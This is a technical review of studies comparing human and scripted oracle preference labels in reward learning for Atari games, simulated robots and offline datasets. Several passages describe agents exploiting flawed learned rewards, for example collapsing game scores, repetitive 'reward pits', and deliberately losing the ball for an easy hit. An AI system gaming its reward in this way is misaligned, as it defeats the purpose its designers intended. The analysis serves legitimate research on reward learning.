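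The BeamRider result could also be luck. Ibarz and colleagues again had one human run for each schedule and three oracle runs, but this time they plotted the spread between the oracle runs. If the labels were equally good, a human run would still beat all three oracle runs in at least one of nine games about 92% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for 2017.

The oracle-trained agents also played BeamRider poorly. They scored about 4,100 in a variant with some extra labels generated automatically from the demonstrations. DQfD trained directly on the game score reached only 5,170, while A3C had reached about 10,000 from oracle labels in 2017. Human feedback therefore beat oracle labels in a game that DQfD played poorly even when trained on the score.

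Human labels were clearly worse than oracle labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as good in the other five games (Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Qbert and Seaquest). Chance could explain some of the losses too. If the labels were equally good, a single human run would still finish below all three oracle runs in about two of the nine games. But a separate analysis of what the reward networks had learned supports the losses, unlike the win.

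### Plotting the learned reward against the score

With oracle labels, an agent can score badly because the reward network doesn't fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximize the learned reward. With human labels, it can also score badly because the labelers make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

To narrow this down, Ibarz and colleagues stopped training, let the finished agents play, and added up both the learned reward and the game score over the same stretches of play. Each stretch gave one point on a graph. Because its scale and zero point are arbitrary, a learned reward counts as perfectly aligned with the score if the points lie on a rising straight line:

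$$\sum_t \hat r(o_t) = a \sum_t r_t + b, \quad a > 0$$

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" graphs the learned reward against the true reward, summed over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and over stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play. The short stretches show whether the network gives reward at the right moments. Over the long ones, small errors in timing and size can cancel out.

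In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. Over 25 steps, the network trained on oracle labels captured whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the network trained on human labels didn't. Over 1,000 steps, both learned rewards followed the score well, and the agents performed about equally. Hero showed a similar pattern. These results partly answer a reviewer for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper. The reviewer doubted that the oracle was a reasonable stand-in for a person and asked whether it often had to choose between clips worth, say, 23 and 24 points. In Qbert, the oracle did make finer distinctions than people, but they hardly affected the agent's performance.

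The two learned rewards also aligned well with the score in Enduro, especially over the longer stretches. The reward learned from human labels did not align well with the score in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge.

The graphs favour the oracle somewhat. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the most successful of three oracle runs but had only one human run. The plotted oracle networks had also learned from about 1,000 automatic labels that marked a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the agent, which the human runs lacked. Small differences between the graphs therefore mean little. For the three failures, however, Ibarz and colleagues could also describe how the labelers' priorities differed from the score.

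Oracle labels produced flawed rewards too. When Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward networks from their best oracle runs and trained new agents on them, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found ways to raise the learned reward while their game scores collapsed. In normal training, new labels can correct such a flaw once the agent starts to exploit it, but only if the labeler considers the behaviour bad.

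In Seaquest, the oracle's labels were part of the problem. The player controls a submarine that must surface for air, but the penalty for ending a game was so small that an agent could make up for it by staying underwater and shooting more enemies. No agent learned to surface. The oracle-trained agents scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for DQfD trained on the score.

A reward model that reproduces the game score imperfectly can still be a better training signal than the score itself. With the automatic labels included, agents trained from oracle labels scored 19 in Pong and 52,000 in Private Eye, compared with 11 and 42,500 for DQfD trained on the score. Learned rewards had also outperformed the true reward in the 2017 robot experiments.

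### Shaping that backfired

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and in Pong the aim is to get the ball past an opponent. Labelers in both games cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues found that dropping the ball was therefore sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit.

If the learned reward were, for example, 1 for a hit and −0.5 for a lost ball, an agent that let a difficult ball go and then hit the easy one would gain 0.5, even though it had given up a life or a point in the actual game. Rewarding hits need not be harmful. In Rahtz's reimplementation, a network trained on oracle labels seemed to give a small reward for hitting the ball in Pong, and the agent still learned to play. The problem arises when the reward for hits outweighs the penalty for losing the ball.

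In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground rooms full of hazards, and rewards are far apart. The labelers punished deaths, which cost nothing in the game's score, and the agent became passive. An invented example shows why. Suppose that an attempt to reach a key succeeds one time in ten and otherwise kills the agent, and that the learned reward gives 5 for the key and −1 for a death. On average the attempt is worth

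$$0.1 \times 5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$$

Standing still is worth 0, so the agent does better by doing that than by making the attempt. Without the punishment, the attempt would be worth 0.5. If the contractors punished deaths in BeamRider, that may have helped, because a player there has plenty to shoot at while staying alive. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to take risks to find any rewards.

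Ibarz and colleagues describe these cases as attempts by the labelers to shape the reward, but some of the shaping may have come from the researchers. In the guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors in 2017, the Breakout entry listed hitting the ball first, then breaking the blocks. The guide also described a clip in which the agent visibly dies as "definitely bad". If the 2018 contractors read the same text, two of the three failures followed from its wording. The Pong entry mentioned only getting the ball past the opponent and not letting it past one's own paddle, so the preference for hitting the ball in that game was probably the labelers' own.

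Human feedback also failed in games that require a lot of exploration. Ibarz and colleagues thought people might have an advantage there, since a person can see which way an agent should go and reward it for setting off. Their analysis of the labels showed that the annotator did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But the learned reward contained what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

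The paper gives no worked example of a pit, but one could form if a labeler prefers clips in which the agent walks towards a ladder. The network may then learn to reward every step in that direction, so the agent can walk towards the ladder, go back and approach it again, collecting the reward each time without ever climbing. The labeler meant to encourage the agent to go further, but the agent only needs to repeat the approach to earn more reward. Shaping of this kind changes which behaviour is best rather than making the same behaviour easier to find.

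Ibarz and colleagues say the pits confirm an earlier argument that people are bad at shaping rewards. They cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which studies how people's feedback changes with the agent's current behaviour. They found that the expert demonstrations guided exploration more consistently. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had oracle labels but no demonstrations made no progress.

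### How much was simple error

People also press the wrong key or misread a clip. Ibarz and colleagues report that 5 to 10% of the human labels were mistakes, but they don't explain how they identified the mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the oracle, the figure would include deliberate reward shaping as well as accidental errors. Their reward network, like the one from 2017, allowed for about 5% wrong labels.

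To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers made a fraction of the oracle's labels wrong and trained agents on them, using demonstrations and 6,800 labels as in the full human runs. Error rates of 5 to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Sparse rewards are a plausible reason. Most pairs of clips from Montezuma's Revenge contain no reward, so their correct label is a tie, and only a few pairs carry information. Suppose 95% of 6,800 pairs are true ties and the labeler gets 5% of all pairs wrong, turning some ties into preferences. The database then contains 323 false preferences from the ties and 323 correct ones from the 340 informative pairs, so about half of the recorded preferences are wrong.

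The human result in Montezuma's Revenge therefore has two explanations, labeling error and the punishment of deaths, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In Breakout and Pong, error seems to explain much less, so the main suspected cause is the labelers' preference for hitting the ball. A NIPS reviewer had complained that it was unclear whether human labels did worse because of inexperience or because people are bad at giving preferences. For these two games, the evidence suggests that the labelers could tell the clips apart well enough but judged them by the wrong criterion.

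Human labeling errors may have done more harm than the same number of errors injected in the noise experiment, because real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Random errors partly cancel out when the network fits thousands of labels, but a labeler who misreads the same situation every time gives the network a consistent wrong pattern to learn.

### Enduro with a different learner

In 2017, human labels beat oracle labels in Enduro, where A3C failed to learn from the oracle. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on oracle labels without demonstrations, as Christiano and colleagues had, but used DQN instead of A3C. They list A3C's score as about 0 with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels, and DQN's as about 1,400 with 3,400 labels and 1,600 with 6,800. The number of labels can't explain the gap, since DQN did far better with 3,400 labels than A3C did with 5,500.

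A3C fails at Enduro even when it is trained on the game score. In the paper that introduced it, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), three versions of A3C all scored about −82. Scores could be negative presumably because the tests began partway through games that people had played, so the agent had points to lose. The original DQN scored 476, and three improved versions scored between 1,217 and 2,077. The DQN of Ibarz and colleagues combines all three improvements.

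DQN's replay buffer may account for much of the difference. A3C learns from each short run of steps once and then discards it, while DQN stores a rare early success in overtaking and can train on it many times. The improved version of DQN more often replays the experiences it predicted worst, which usually include rare rewards. Ibarz and colleagues also recalculated the learned reward at each replay, so an old overtaking manoeuvre could be rewarded as soon as the reward model had learned its value.

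Oracle labels therefore contained enough information to learn Enduro, so the oracle's failure in 2017 depended on the learner. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, because Ibarz and colleagues changed more than the learner. They also used one reward network instead of three, picked clips at random, kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000, and added further measures against overfitting. Christiano and colleagues had covered both the score and the speedometer, but Ibarz and colleagues mention covering only the score. If the speedometer was visible, it could have helped the network to recognise good driving. Neither group tried its learner with the other's reward network. The learner is still the most likely main cause, since A3C also fails when it receives the score itself.

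A more important gap is that no run trained DQN on human labels without demonstrations. In 2018, every agent trained by people had already seen an expert overtake cars, so the labelers did not need to get it started on overtaking. Human and oracle labels could therefore perform about equally in Enduro in 2018 even if human labels had a real advantage in 2017.

The demonstrations could also have hidden a difference between the labelers. In Enduro, the expert averaged only 641 points, and oracle-trained agents scored about 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels, compared with 1,600 without either. Rohin Shah concluded in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the study that poor demonstrations override the more accurate information in the preferences. This would have hurt both the human-trained and the oracle-trained agents in Enduro.

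The learners' ranking is reversed in BeamRider, where A3C scored 10,000 and DQN only 3,000 to 4,000 from oracle labels without demonstrations. So in both Atari games where human labels beat the oracle's, they did so with the learner that made worse use of oracle labels. This could be a coincidence, and human labels don't always win with the weaker learner. In Breakout, A3C scored 20 from oracle labels and DQN up to 100, yet human labels did not beat the oracle's with A3C.

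Human labels did not beat oracle labels in both studies on any of the six shared games. The table follows the papers' own descriptions. For 2017, "similar" includes games in which human labels were slightly worse.

| Game | Better labels in 2017 (A3C, no demonstrations) | Better labels in 2018 (DQfD, with demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Similar | Human |
| Breakout | Similar, though Leike and colleagues list it as a failure of the method | Oracle |
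| Enduro | Human | Similar |
| Pong | Similar | Oracle |
| Qbert | Oracle | Similar |
| Seaquest | Similar | Similar |

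## A crowd experiment in which people and the oracle labeled the same clips

In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, people and the oracle labeled different clips, because each agent produced its own. If the human-trained agent did better, the cause could have been the labels or the clips. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had people and the oracle label the same clips in the first round. The agents trained on human labels were ahead on all three tasks after that round but behind on all three by the end of training.

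The tasks were to make Walker, the simulated two-legged robot, stand, walk and run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on human labels, on oracle labels and directly on the task reward, for 500,000 steps each. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for simulated robots. The reward networks received 100 labeled pairs in each of ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000.

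Fifty people judged each pair, choosing from the same four answers as in 2017, and the majority answer became the label. The 2,033 participants came from 46 countries and gave about 280,000 answers. Pooling fifty answers per pair removes much of the random error. If each person independently picked the better clip 60% of the time, a majority of fifty would pick it about 90% of the time. So when the crowd's label differs from the oracle's, a wrong key press is unlikely to be the reason.

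Metcalf and colleagues averaged ten runs per condition, whereas the earlier studies had a single run with human labels. But the ten runs probably shared one set of labels. Fifty answers on each of 200 pairs, over ten rounds and three tasks, come to 300,000, which is close to the number they collected. Ten separate sets would have needed three million. To vary the human labels between runs, they drew a random 100 of the 200 pairs in each round. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the effect of which clips the crowd saw.

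They scored each agent by its task return as a fraction of the directly trained agent's at the same point in training, averaged over the steps:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t^{\text{labels}}}{r_t^{\text{direct}}}$$

### An early lead

For the first 10,000 steps the agents acted at random and then explored, with no information about any task, so they were identical in every condition. Metcalf and colleagues took 200 pairs of clips from this period and asked the crowd which clip was the better example of standing, of walking and of running. They dropped 27 pairs that the crowd couldn't judge and had the oracle label the other 173, so they had both crowd and oracle labels for the same pairs. From the second round on, the agents had learned different things and produced different clips, so only the first round isolates the effect of the labels.

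The table gives normalized returns after 20,000 steps of training on first-round labels, followed by the averages before and after the last round of labeling in the full runs.

| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
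| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels led by 0.12 on standing, 0.18 on walking and 0.05 on running. Metcalf and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, but they do give the spread between runs for the first 190,000 steps, which was 0.12 to 0.19 for standing and 0.14 to 0.28 for walking. If the spread after the first round was similar, the leads on standing and walking were each a little under two standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold for significance, and the lead on running could easily be chance. Human labels led on all three tasks, which is some evidence of a real advantage, but weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the crowd judged the same clips for every task.

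The ratio can also make a small difference look large. Early in training, the agent trained directly on the task reward still performs poorly too, especially at running, which is hard to learn with SAC. A score of 1.01 there probably means that both agents were still running badly, and a few extra points of return would change the ratio a lot.

Any early lead the human-trained agents had was brief. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, the two kinds of labels did almost equally well. On standing and running, the average slightly favours the oracle even though it includes the early steps, so if the human-trained agents did start ahead in the full runs, they must have lost the lead well before labeling ended.

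### A late reversal

After the last round of labels, the oracle-trained agents clearly outperformed those trained on human labels. Their lead was largest on standing, at 0.35. The spread between runs was now 0.05 or less, so chance differences between training runs can't explain that lead. The agents that learned to stand from human labels had hardly improved on their earlier average.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide an agent less well than the oracle once its behaviour is close to the target, and they list among their main findings that labeling becomes challenging at that point. The crowd's answers make this less clear. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Elsewhere in the paper, Metcalf and colleagues take this rise as a sign that choosing had become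 easier. On the standing task, people agreed strongly on most pairs by the eighth round, yet over training as a whole their labels matched the oracle's less often than on the other two tasks, and the agents ended furthest behind. People seem to have settled on a shared idea of good standing that differed from the task reward.

The instructions may have contributed to the result on walking. Metcalf and colleagues reused the Walker guide from 2017, which put movement to the right first and height second. In the frames they print, the agent that people trained to walk is running, with both feet off the ground at once. Running still counts as good walking under the guide's wording.

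The gap opened when the labels stopped, which suggests a further cause. The agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed learned reward and could exploit its flaws, as some of Ibarz and colleagues' agents had. The oracle-trained agents also went without new labels, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The shared labels may have made such flaws more common in the human condition. If ten runs used one collection, most of them learned in later rounds from clips that another run's agent had produced. An oracle can label each agent's own clips without human effort. Metcalf and colleagues don't say whether theirs did. If it did, part of the late reversal came from the difference in clips.

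### Ties or shaping

Christiano and colleagues attributed the cases where human feedback beat oracle labels to reward shaping, while Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. In the first round, the crowd called some pairs a tie. The oracle never did, because two clips almost never earn exactly the same task reward on Walker, so its labels favored one clip even when both showed a robot flailing on the ground.

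When two clips are nearly equal in value, the oracle's choice of a winner can mislead the reward network. Suppose the clips are worth 5.1 and 5.0. A labeler who followed the Bradley-Terry model would pick the first clip about 52% of the time. A tie label trains the network to predict 50%, which is close to that, while the oracle's label pushes the prediction towards 100%.

If this explanation is correct, people only have to decline to rank clips that are about equally bad, and they need no insight into how a robot learns to walk. The shaping explanation requires more of them, because they would sometimes have to prefer the clip with less task reward, and those preferences would have to help the agent.

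The crowd's labels differed from the oracle's both because people called some pairs ties and because they sometimes picked the opposite clip. In the first round, the labels matched on 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Ties count as mismatches, so at most a quarter of the walking labels were ties. Metcalf and colleagues report that the share of ties was similar on all three tasks. Since 42% of the running labels didn't match, the crowd and the oracle must have picked opposite clips in roughly a sixth or more of the running pairs. Because the share of ties was similar across tasks, it also doesn't explain why human labels helped so much more on walking than on running.

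Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement among people, which removed the doubtful cases. The normalized return fell from 0.66 to 0.55 on standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 on walking, but rose from 1.01 to 1.08 on running. The lead over the oracle almost disappeared on standing, and the oracle was now ahead on walking. These drops fit the idea that the pairs without a clear winner were useful. But the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task, so such pairs can't have been useful on their own. Selecting by agreement may also have left a narrower range of behaviour to learn from, which would hurt the agent regardless of the labels.

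The reward network was trained on only the majority label, so a vote of 26 to 24 had the same effect as a unanimous one. Any benefit from people's uncertainty must therefore have come through the ties.

The experiment lacked a control in which the oracle could also report ties. Lee and colleagues had already defined such an oracle for *B-Pref*. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) introduced the reward learner that Metcalf and colleagues used, and it includes results for an oracle that calls a tie when the clips' returns differ by less than 0.5% of the agent's recent average return. With the same version of the reward learner on the walking task, allowing ties raised the normalized return from 0.90 to 0.91 with 1,000 labels and from 0.74 to 0.79 with 200, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.60 with 50. An older learner, PEBBLE, gained more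 with 200 labels, rising from 0.52 to 0.67.

These are averages over whole training runs, with a spread of around 0.2 between runs, so they aren't a direct test of the first-round result. The simulated ties may also have involved different pairs from the ones people would call equal. Still, this learner's gains are small compared with the crowd's lead of 0.18 on walking. Ties may have contributed to that lead, but they probably don't account for all of it.

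The first-round labels would allow a sharper test without new labeling. One set of agents could learn from the crowd's ties and the oracle's choices on all other pairs. Another could learn from the crowd's choices, with the oracle deciding the pairs that people had tied. If the first set kept the early lead, ties would be enough to explain it. If only the second did, the lead would come from the pairs where people and the oracle preferred opposite clips. That would suggest shaping, though the shaping could still come from the written instructions, as on Ant.

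### Comparisons since then

Another experiment from the same year suggests that disagreement with a scripted labeler need not affect learning speed much. *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in which an upper level proposes subgoals, such as a position to reach on the way to the goal, and a lower level learns to reach them. Labelers compared pairs of subgoals instead of clips, and could call a tie. Human labels differed from scripted ones 10 to 20% of the time on FetchPush, in which a robot arm pushes a block, and Four Rooms, a navigation task. The agents learned at similar speeds with either kind of label.

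This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues had only one human run on each task, against five scripted runs. Their design also limits the harm a wrong label can do, because the lower level has its own reward for reaching a subgoal and never trains on the labels. The method also needed few labels. In a test with scripted labels, agents took about 3,500 episodes to reach full success with no labels, 1,820 with ten labels every 100 episodes, and 1,406 with twenty times as many. Since the extra labels helped so little, more accurate labels may not help much either.

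The scripted labeler in Four Rooms also differed from an ordinary oracle. The task only requires the agent to reach a point in another room, but the script used a hand-written reward that leads the agent from one room to the next. The researchers had thus already supplied the kind of intermediate guidance that people are supposed to add. Human labels did no better than the script's, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would have beaten labels computed from the task reward alone.

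No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used new labelers to repeat the comparison between people and an oracle. Several related studies address different questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates its crowd with a pre-trained oracle. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses real people, but they score the agent's behaviour in real time, and software converts the scores into preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tests its method on human labels collected by an earlier project.

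In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) recruited five volunteers as new labelers to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, with a budget of 400 comparisons. They wanted to compare two ways of learning from human labels, so they did not include a matching run with an oracle. Their set-up would also have made such a comparison harder to interpret. They displayed each clip's total reward above it as a rough guide, which gave the volunteers the number an oracle would use. They also asked the volunteers to avoid ties, and Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to tie answers.

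## Benchmarks that treat people as imperfect oracles

Few research groups can afford a crowd as large as the one Metcalf and colleagues recruited, so most simulate the labelers. Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* because they considered real human input too slow and costly for routine testing. Its simulated labelers all start from the task reward but make several kinds of error that people might make, so the benchmark models a person as an imperfect oracle.

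### Adding errors to the task reward

*B-Pref*'s simulated labeler prefers the first clip with probability

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(o^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{2} \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(o^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the task reward $r$ in place of the learned reward and two added settings. The first, $\beta$, controls how closely the labeler follows the reward. At zero the labeler guesses, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches an oracle. The second, $\gamma$, puts extra weight on the end of a clip of $H$ steps, since people may remember the ending best. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a step twenty steps before the end counts about 12% as much as the last one.

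Three more settings act outside the formula. A labeler that makes mistakes reverses its answer with a fixed probability. One that skips queries discards a pair if even the better clip earns too little reward. One that allows ties calls two clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold, which *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable labels, gives as

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\, R_{\text{avg}}\, \epsilon$$

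Here $T$ is the length of an episode, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.1. At that value, two clips tie if their total rewards differ by less than a tenth of the agent's average reward per clip.

None of these settings can produce a labeler who prioritises posture. In the earlier invented example, an upright Ant that crept forward earned 36 points and one that slid on its back earned 75. No value of $\beta$ makes the upright robot the more likely choice. Random mistakes sometimes favour it, but they are equally common in every other pair, so the reward network can't learn from them that posture matters. If the labeler called the pair a tie, it would be neutral, and if the labeler skipped it, it would be removed. Extra weight on the ending wouldn't change the preference, because both robots move at a steady speed.

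That last setting comes close to a labeler who rewards progress. It can prefer a robot that struggles at first and ends at a run over one that crawls throughout and earns slightly more in total. But this only works if the progress already earns task reward. In Enduro, catching up with a car earns nothing until the agent passes it, so the extra weight gives the agent no credit for catching up.

*B-Pref* therefore assumes that no simulated labeler agrees with the task reward more often than the oracle does. A simulated defect could still happen to help the learner earn a higher return, as ties sometimes did in the tests with scripted labelers. But *B-Pref* can't show whether people would do better than the oracle, because its labelers have no criteria of their own. This limitation is easy to miss when *RIME* calls the oracle's answers "ground-truth preferences". By that standard, a contractor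 who picked the upright Ant would have made an error, and a method designed to filter out errors might discard the label.

Oracle labels are still standard in recent work, such as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

### Human and scripted labels on the same recordings

Fixed datasets make it cheaper to use real people. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recordings of earlier behaviour, so researchers can collect labels once and reuse them for any number of runs. People and a script can also label the same clips.

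Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did this for twelve datasets. Four came from walking and hopping robots, four from AntMaze, in which the Ant robot has to find its way to a goal, and four from a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. They labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset, trained agents with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline learner, and averaged the results over eight runs.

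Their contribution was a new reward network, a transformer. The 2017 network rewards each step on its own and weights all steps equally. The transformer bases each step's reward on the clip so far and also learns how much each step matters, so a clip's value becomes $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. On the robots and in AntMaze, a score of 0 matches a random policy's performance and 100 matches an expert's. For the arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

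| Tasks | Task reward | Simple network, scripted labels | Simple network, human labels | Transformer, scripted labels | Transformer, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 79.60 | 62.43 | 80.10 | 83.72 |
| AntMaze | 58.79 | 26.31 | 20.16 | 50.00 | 49.35 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 77.31 | 72.81 | 77.63 | 74.68 |

With the transformer, human labels came within 0.65 points of the task reward on walking and hopping. Given the spread between runs, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the ranking could easily have been reversed. The 9.4-point shortfall in AntMaze is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

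On some individual datasets, training on human labels scored higher than training on the task reward. On hopper-medium-replay the lead was 84.54 to 83.06, which is negligible because the runs with the task reward had a standard deviation of 15.80. On walker2d-medium-expert, half of which shows an expert walking, the lead was 110.13 to 107.75, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 2.02. That gap is about three standard errors, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. But scripted labels reached 109.99, and all six combinations of labels and reward networks that Kim and colleagues tried beat the task reward on this dataset, so the result isn't evidence that people can beat an oracle. Like the 2017 robot results, it is evidence against treating training directly on the task reward as an upper bound.

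Scripted labels did slightly better than human labels in the direct comparison. With the transformer, scripted labels scored higher on seven of the twelve datasets and human labels on four, and one was nearly tied. The human labels' lead on walking and hopping comes entirely from hopper-medium-expert, where they scored 69 and scripted labels scored 39, both with standard deviations of about 30. Without that dataset, scripted labels would lead on these tasks by about five points.

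The two largest AntMaze differences were both in the large maze. Human labels beat scripted labels 42 to 23 on one set of recordings, and scripted labels won 45 to 20 on another. Both gaps are too large to come from chance variation between training runs. But the eight runs shared one set of human labels, so the human labels' advantage could depend on which 1,000 pairs people happened to judge.

AntMaze is a poor test of labels for two other reasons. Its task reward is zero until the robot reaches the goal, so a strict oracle would call most pairs a tie. But in an example from Kim and colleagues, the script picks the robot closer to the goal, so it must have used a measure of distance and was already rewarding progress. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* also describes a bug in the environment. The recordings come from episodes with varying goals, but the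 test always uses the same one. In that paper's experiments, making the test match the recordings cut IQL's score with the task reward from 62.0 to 1.5 on one medium-maze dataset and from 59.8 to 14.5 on one large-maze dataset.

Kim and colleagues found that people and the script often disagreed, which they attribute to the script's inability to consider the behaviour's context. In their example, the robot nearer the goal is lying on its back, and the human labeler prefers the other one. The instructions required this choice, because labelers had to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. As with the 2017 Ant, the researchers had written the posture rule themselves.

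The same disagreement makes scripted labels unreliable for testing new methods. With the simple network, switching from scripted to human labels lowered the walking and hopping score by 17 points. A researcher who tested that network only on scripted labels would have expected it to work nearly as well as the task reward.

### Datasets on which almost any reward works

A learned reward that matches the task reward may still contain very little information. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced every reward in a set of standard offline datasets with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. They then trained agents as usual. These are their scores with Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), one of four learners they tried:

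| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On Hopper, the constant reward did better than the true one. The reason is that offline learners stay close to the behaviour in the recordings. AWR imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than usual:

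$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$ in state $s$, $V$ is the average reward from that state, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the action's weight. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1, so the agent copies the recordings. If they show competent behaviour, the agent behaves competently too.

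A constant reward can also carry information about the task because, as Shin and colleagues point out, a recording that ends early collects less total reward. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a positive constant favours recordings in which the robot stays up. Christiano and colleagues had deliberately removed this hint.

Shin and colleagues' main results don't cover Walker, AntMaze or IQL, so they don't apply directly to everything in *Preference Transformer*. But IQL also learns its policy by imitating recorded actions and favouring the better ones, and the Hopper data in *Preference Transformer* are of the same kind as theirs. A score close to the one obtained with the task reward is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good.

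A very low score is more informative, because a wrong reward can do more harm than an uninformative one. On hopper-medium-replay, the simple network trained on human labels scored 11.56, compared with 83.06 for the task reward. It must have learned to assign higher reward to the wrong parts of the recordings.

The maze data in the last row of the table come from a ball moving between random points, so imitation is not enough to reach a particular goal. Shin and colleagues ran a small pilot study on this task with six participants, who each answered 100 comparisons. Agents trained on 15 comparisons chosen from the pooled answers scored 122.6. With 15 scripted labels, the same selection method covered 86.4% of the distance from a random policy to direct training, which is

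$$44.8 + 0.864 \times (134.6 - 44.8) \approx 122.4$$

Human and scripted labels therefore worked equally well on a task where the reward clearly matters. When Shin and colleagues chose the comparisons at random, human labels led to a score of 122.5 and scripted labels to about 109. This difference is only suggestive, because they don't report the spread between runs and the participants and the script labeled different pairs. Neither kind of label did as well as direct training.

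### The same labels with different learners

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* reports that Kim and colleagues' transformer, combined with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. CQL is an offline learner that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings. The same transformer with IQL gave similar results with either kind of label. So did the paper's own method, DPPO, which learns a policy from the comparisons without a reward function. The authors conclude that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted preferences as interchangeable.

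This is relevant to the claim about return, but the advantage depended on the learner, as it had in Enduro. CQL also performed worse overall, averaging 62.2 with human labels on the walking, hopping and running tasks, compared with 67.8 for IQL and 78.8 for DPPO.

Scores of this kind also vary considerably between research groups. In the same paper, a rerun of the transformer with IQL on hopper-medium-replay, using Kim and colleagues' labels and code, scored 59.7, compared with the 84.5 that Kim and colleagues had reported. The rerun's five runs had a standard deviation of 25.8. This gap between groups is larger than most of the gaps between scores from human labels and scores from scripted ones.

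In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared the labels on a larger scale. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics, gave them instructions and five worked examples, and discarded the work of anyone who disagreed too often with the researchers on a set of test pairs. They then trained three offline learners on crowd labels, scripted labels and the task reward, with three runs each. The table shows average scores over nine datasets of walking, hopping and running robots.

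| Learner | Task reward | Simple network, scripted labels | Simple network, crowd labels | Transformer, scripted labels | Transformer, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

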